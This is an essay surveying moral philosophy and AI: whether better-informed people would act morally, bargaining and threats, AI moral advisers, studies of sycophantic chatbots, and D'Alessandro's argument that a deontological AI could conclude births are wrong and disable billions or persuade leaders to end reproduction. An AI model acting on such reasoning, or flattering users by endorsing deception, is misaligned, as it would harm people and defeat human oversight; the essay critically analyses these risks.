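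A superintelligent adviser would correct false beliefs about the world and obvious errors of reasoning, which would end some moral disputes. But people may not ask it to examine their values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Most people buying a birthday present for a partner would still buy it even if they suspected that, after endless reflection, they would rather spend the money on strangers.

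MacAskill and Moorhouse think the outlook is poor whether or not there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, good advisers might all discover them. But Forethought's essay argues that most people would probably find the truth strange, and that it might require a lot of them. Philosophers called internalists think nobody can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without feeling some reluctance to steal. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn the truth, like the people who don't press the button. Externalists think someone can believe this and feel no reluctance. In that case, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, as some of the ethicists seem to do when they eat meat.

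If there are no such facts, a person's moral standard might be whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. People would start with different intuitions and would have to decide how to reflect, for example how much to value consistency and how far to let an argument move them from their starting views. Even two people who concluded that only happiness matters might disagree about which minds can be happy and which experiences are best. If two people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

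This matters so much to MacAskill and Moorhouse because they are asking how to reach a nearly ideal future, and believe that a single large moral mistake could lose most of its value. Preventing harm requires much less agreement. People who disagree about all ten questions can still agree that nobody should poison a river when doing so saves only a third of what the damage costs. For ordinary wrongdoing, MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about motivation are more worrying than their doubts about agreement.

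Great wealth might make even a low *w* enough to motivate someone to help others, because a person who already has everything money can buy gives up little by helping. But billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn, according to Forethought's figures. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.

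### Bargains in place of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. For example, dumping saves the factory's mostly selfish owner 100 and costs his neighbours 300. If they pay him 150 not to dump, he is 50 better off than if he had dumped and they are 150 better off, without anyone having to learn what is right.

In practice, a few hundred neighbours would struggle to agree on who should pay and to trust the owner to keep his word. AI agents could make such deals easy to arrange and hard to break. Forethought's essay describes a much larger deal, between one group that wants a familiar sort of good society and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group had our galaxy and the second had all the others, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

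Some values make trade harder. Two groups that each want as many resources as possible, for incompatible uses, can do little better than split them. People who think worship is what matters but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Those with nothing to trade, such as farm animals, depend on others giving something up for their sake. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, or a few people could hold so much power that they don't need to bargain.

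Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose an owner would lose 20 by dumping and would never have considered it. He could still threaten to dump unless the neighbours pay him 150. If they believe him, paying is better for them than losing 300, but they end up 150 worse off than if he had never learned how much the waste would hurt them. Technology that makes promises unbreakable could also make threats unbreakable. Some people would refuse to pay, and some owners would then carry out their threats.

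In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill calls compromise the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. But he guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only 5–10% of what it could be. A reader replying beneath the summary asked whether threats would still be so bad if there are moral facts, since more intelligent people should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. Better judgment might stop someone who makes threats for a mistaken cause. But the owner who demands 150 needn't be mistaken about morality, because he only wants the money.

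MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to rely on many different AI advisers, so their argument doesn't require a single AI. But AI systems with goals of their own would complicate bargaining, because they would want a share as well.

### An AI moral adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu make a more modest proposal for an AI that would help people live up to the values they already have. They borrow from the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the facts, has no stake in the matter and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser would start from the user's own principles and point out relevant facts, biases and inconsistencies.

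Someone who cares about both animals and cheap food, for instance, could ask the adviser which meals on a menu cause the least suffering for under $10. This would help the students who thought factory farming was wrong but bought its products anyway, if they had just not been paying attention. It would do less for the mostly selfish owner. If he sincerely believes that his neighbours count equally, the adviser can tell him that he is being inconsistent, but he can fix that by changing either his conduct or his principles. If he has only selfish principles, the adviser has no inconsistency to point out.

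People seem ready to take moral advice from AI. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The ratings show only how the advice sounded to them, and people may sometimes dislike good advice.

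An earlier experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, published in 2023, suggests that people also follow such advice when it is arbitrary. ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants' judgements shifted towards the answer they read, whether it supported or opposed the sacrifice. Most said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

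In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated that model more highly and were more willing to use it again.

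These experiments measured opinions and intentions, and the models have since changed, so they don't show how a carefully designed adviser would affect people's conduct over a year. But they suggest that a moral adviser would face the same commercial pressure as a shopping assistant that gives unwelcome warnings.

### When a moral AI is dangerous

Instead of teaching people morality, developers could give moral principles to an AI that acts on its own. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that such an AI could follow a respectable moral theory faithfully and still threaten humanity. He concentrates on deontology, the family of theories in which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. These theories look like a safe choice because most contain strong rules against causing harm.

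Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equal benefit. Suppose an AI counts harm ten times as heavily as benefit, and a typical life contains 70 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The AI would count creating that life as 100 units of harm and 70 of benefit. It would therefore conclude that having children is wrong, even though the children would be glad to be alive, and it could reach this conclusion without misunderstanding anything. The philosopher David Benatar accepts a related argument and its implication that human extinction would be better.

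An AI might hold this view without acting on it, because deontologists usually say that each agent should avoid doing wrong, not that it should stop everyone else from doing wrong. D'Alessandro describes two ways it could still become dangerous. First, the AI might expect people to use it later to help settle other galaxies, and so to help create vastly more people than are alive today. If it aims to minimise the wrongs it will commit itself, disabling ten billion people now could seem the lesser wrong. Second, it might try to persuade people to stop having children. Few moral theories forbid honest persuasion, and an extremely persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders.

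Other versions of deontology have different dangers. Some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up, and one of their proposals is to toss a weighted coin when choosing whether to save a larger or a smaller group. An AI that followed this proposal would allow extinction one time in three if it had to choose between the death of everyone and the death of half of humanity.

Adding a rule that overrides the theory and forbids any risk of serious harm would forbid nearly everything, because almost any action has some tiny chance of causing such harm. If the rule instead allowed any action with less than a 1% chance of disaster, the AI could take 100 separate actions that each carry a 0.9% chance, and together these would make a disaster about 60% likely. That rule would also give the AI no guidance when every option exceeds the limit, even if one would kill a thousand people and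 another would kill everyone.

D'Alessandro could lower the weight on harm. If harm counted twice as much as benefit, the typical life above would come out well ahead, at 70 against 20. But he points out that a lower weight makes the theory less like deontology and more like one that simply seeks the best results, and an AI with that aim might kill some people whenever it calculated that this would help others more.

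Today's language models have learned from a great deal of human writing and don't act on one explicit theory. Nearly everyone in that writing treats "humanity should end" as a sign that an argument has gone wrong, and a model might pick up this habit along with the theories. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on AI to have the common sense and caution that stop people from acting on such conclusions. He seems right about a system designed to follow its principles whatever they imply, but it is less clear whether he is right about a model that has absorbed ordinary moral judgement.

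Even if an AI knew what was right, people would still have to decide whether to believe it. Their confidence would depend on whether the developers chose the right principles, whether training instilled them, whether the AI applies them correctly, and whether its shortcuts are accurate when a full calculation would take too long. If each of these is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. That may be high enough for taking the AI's advice about charity, but it is far too low for letting the AI do something that nobody could undo.
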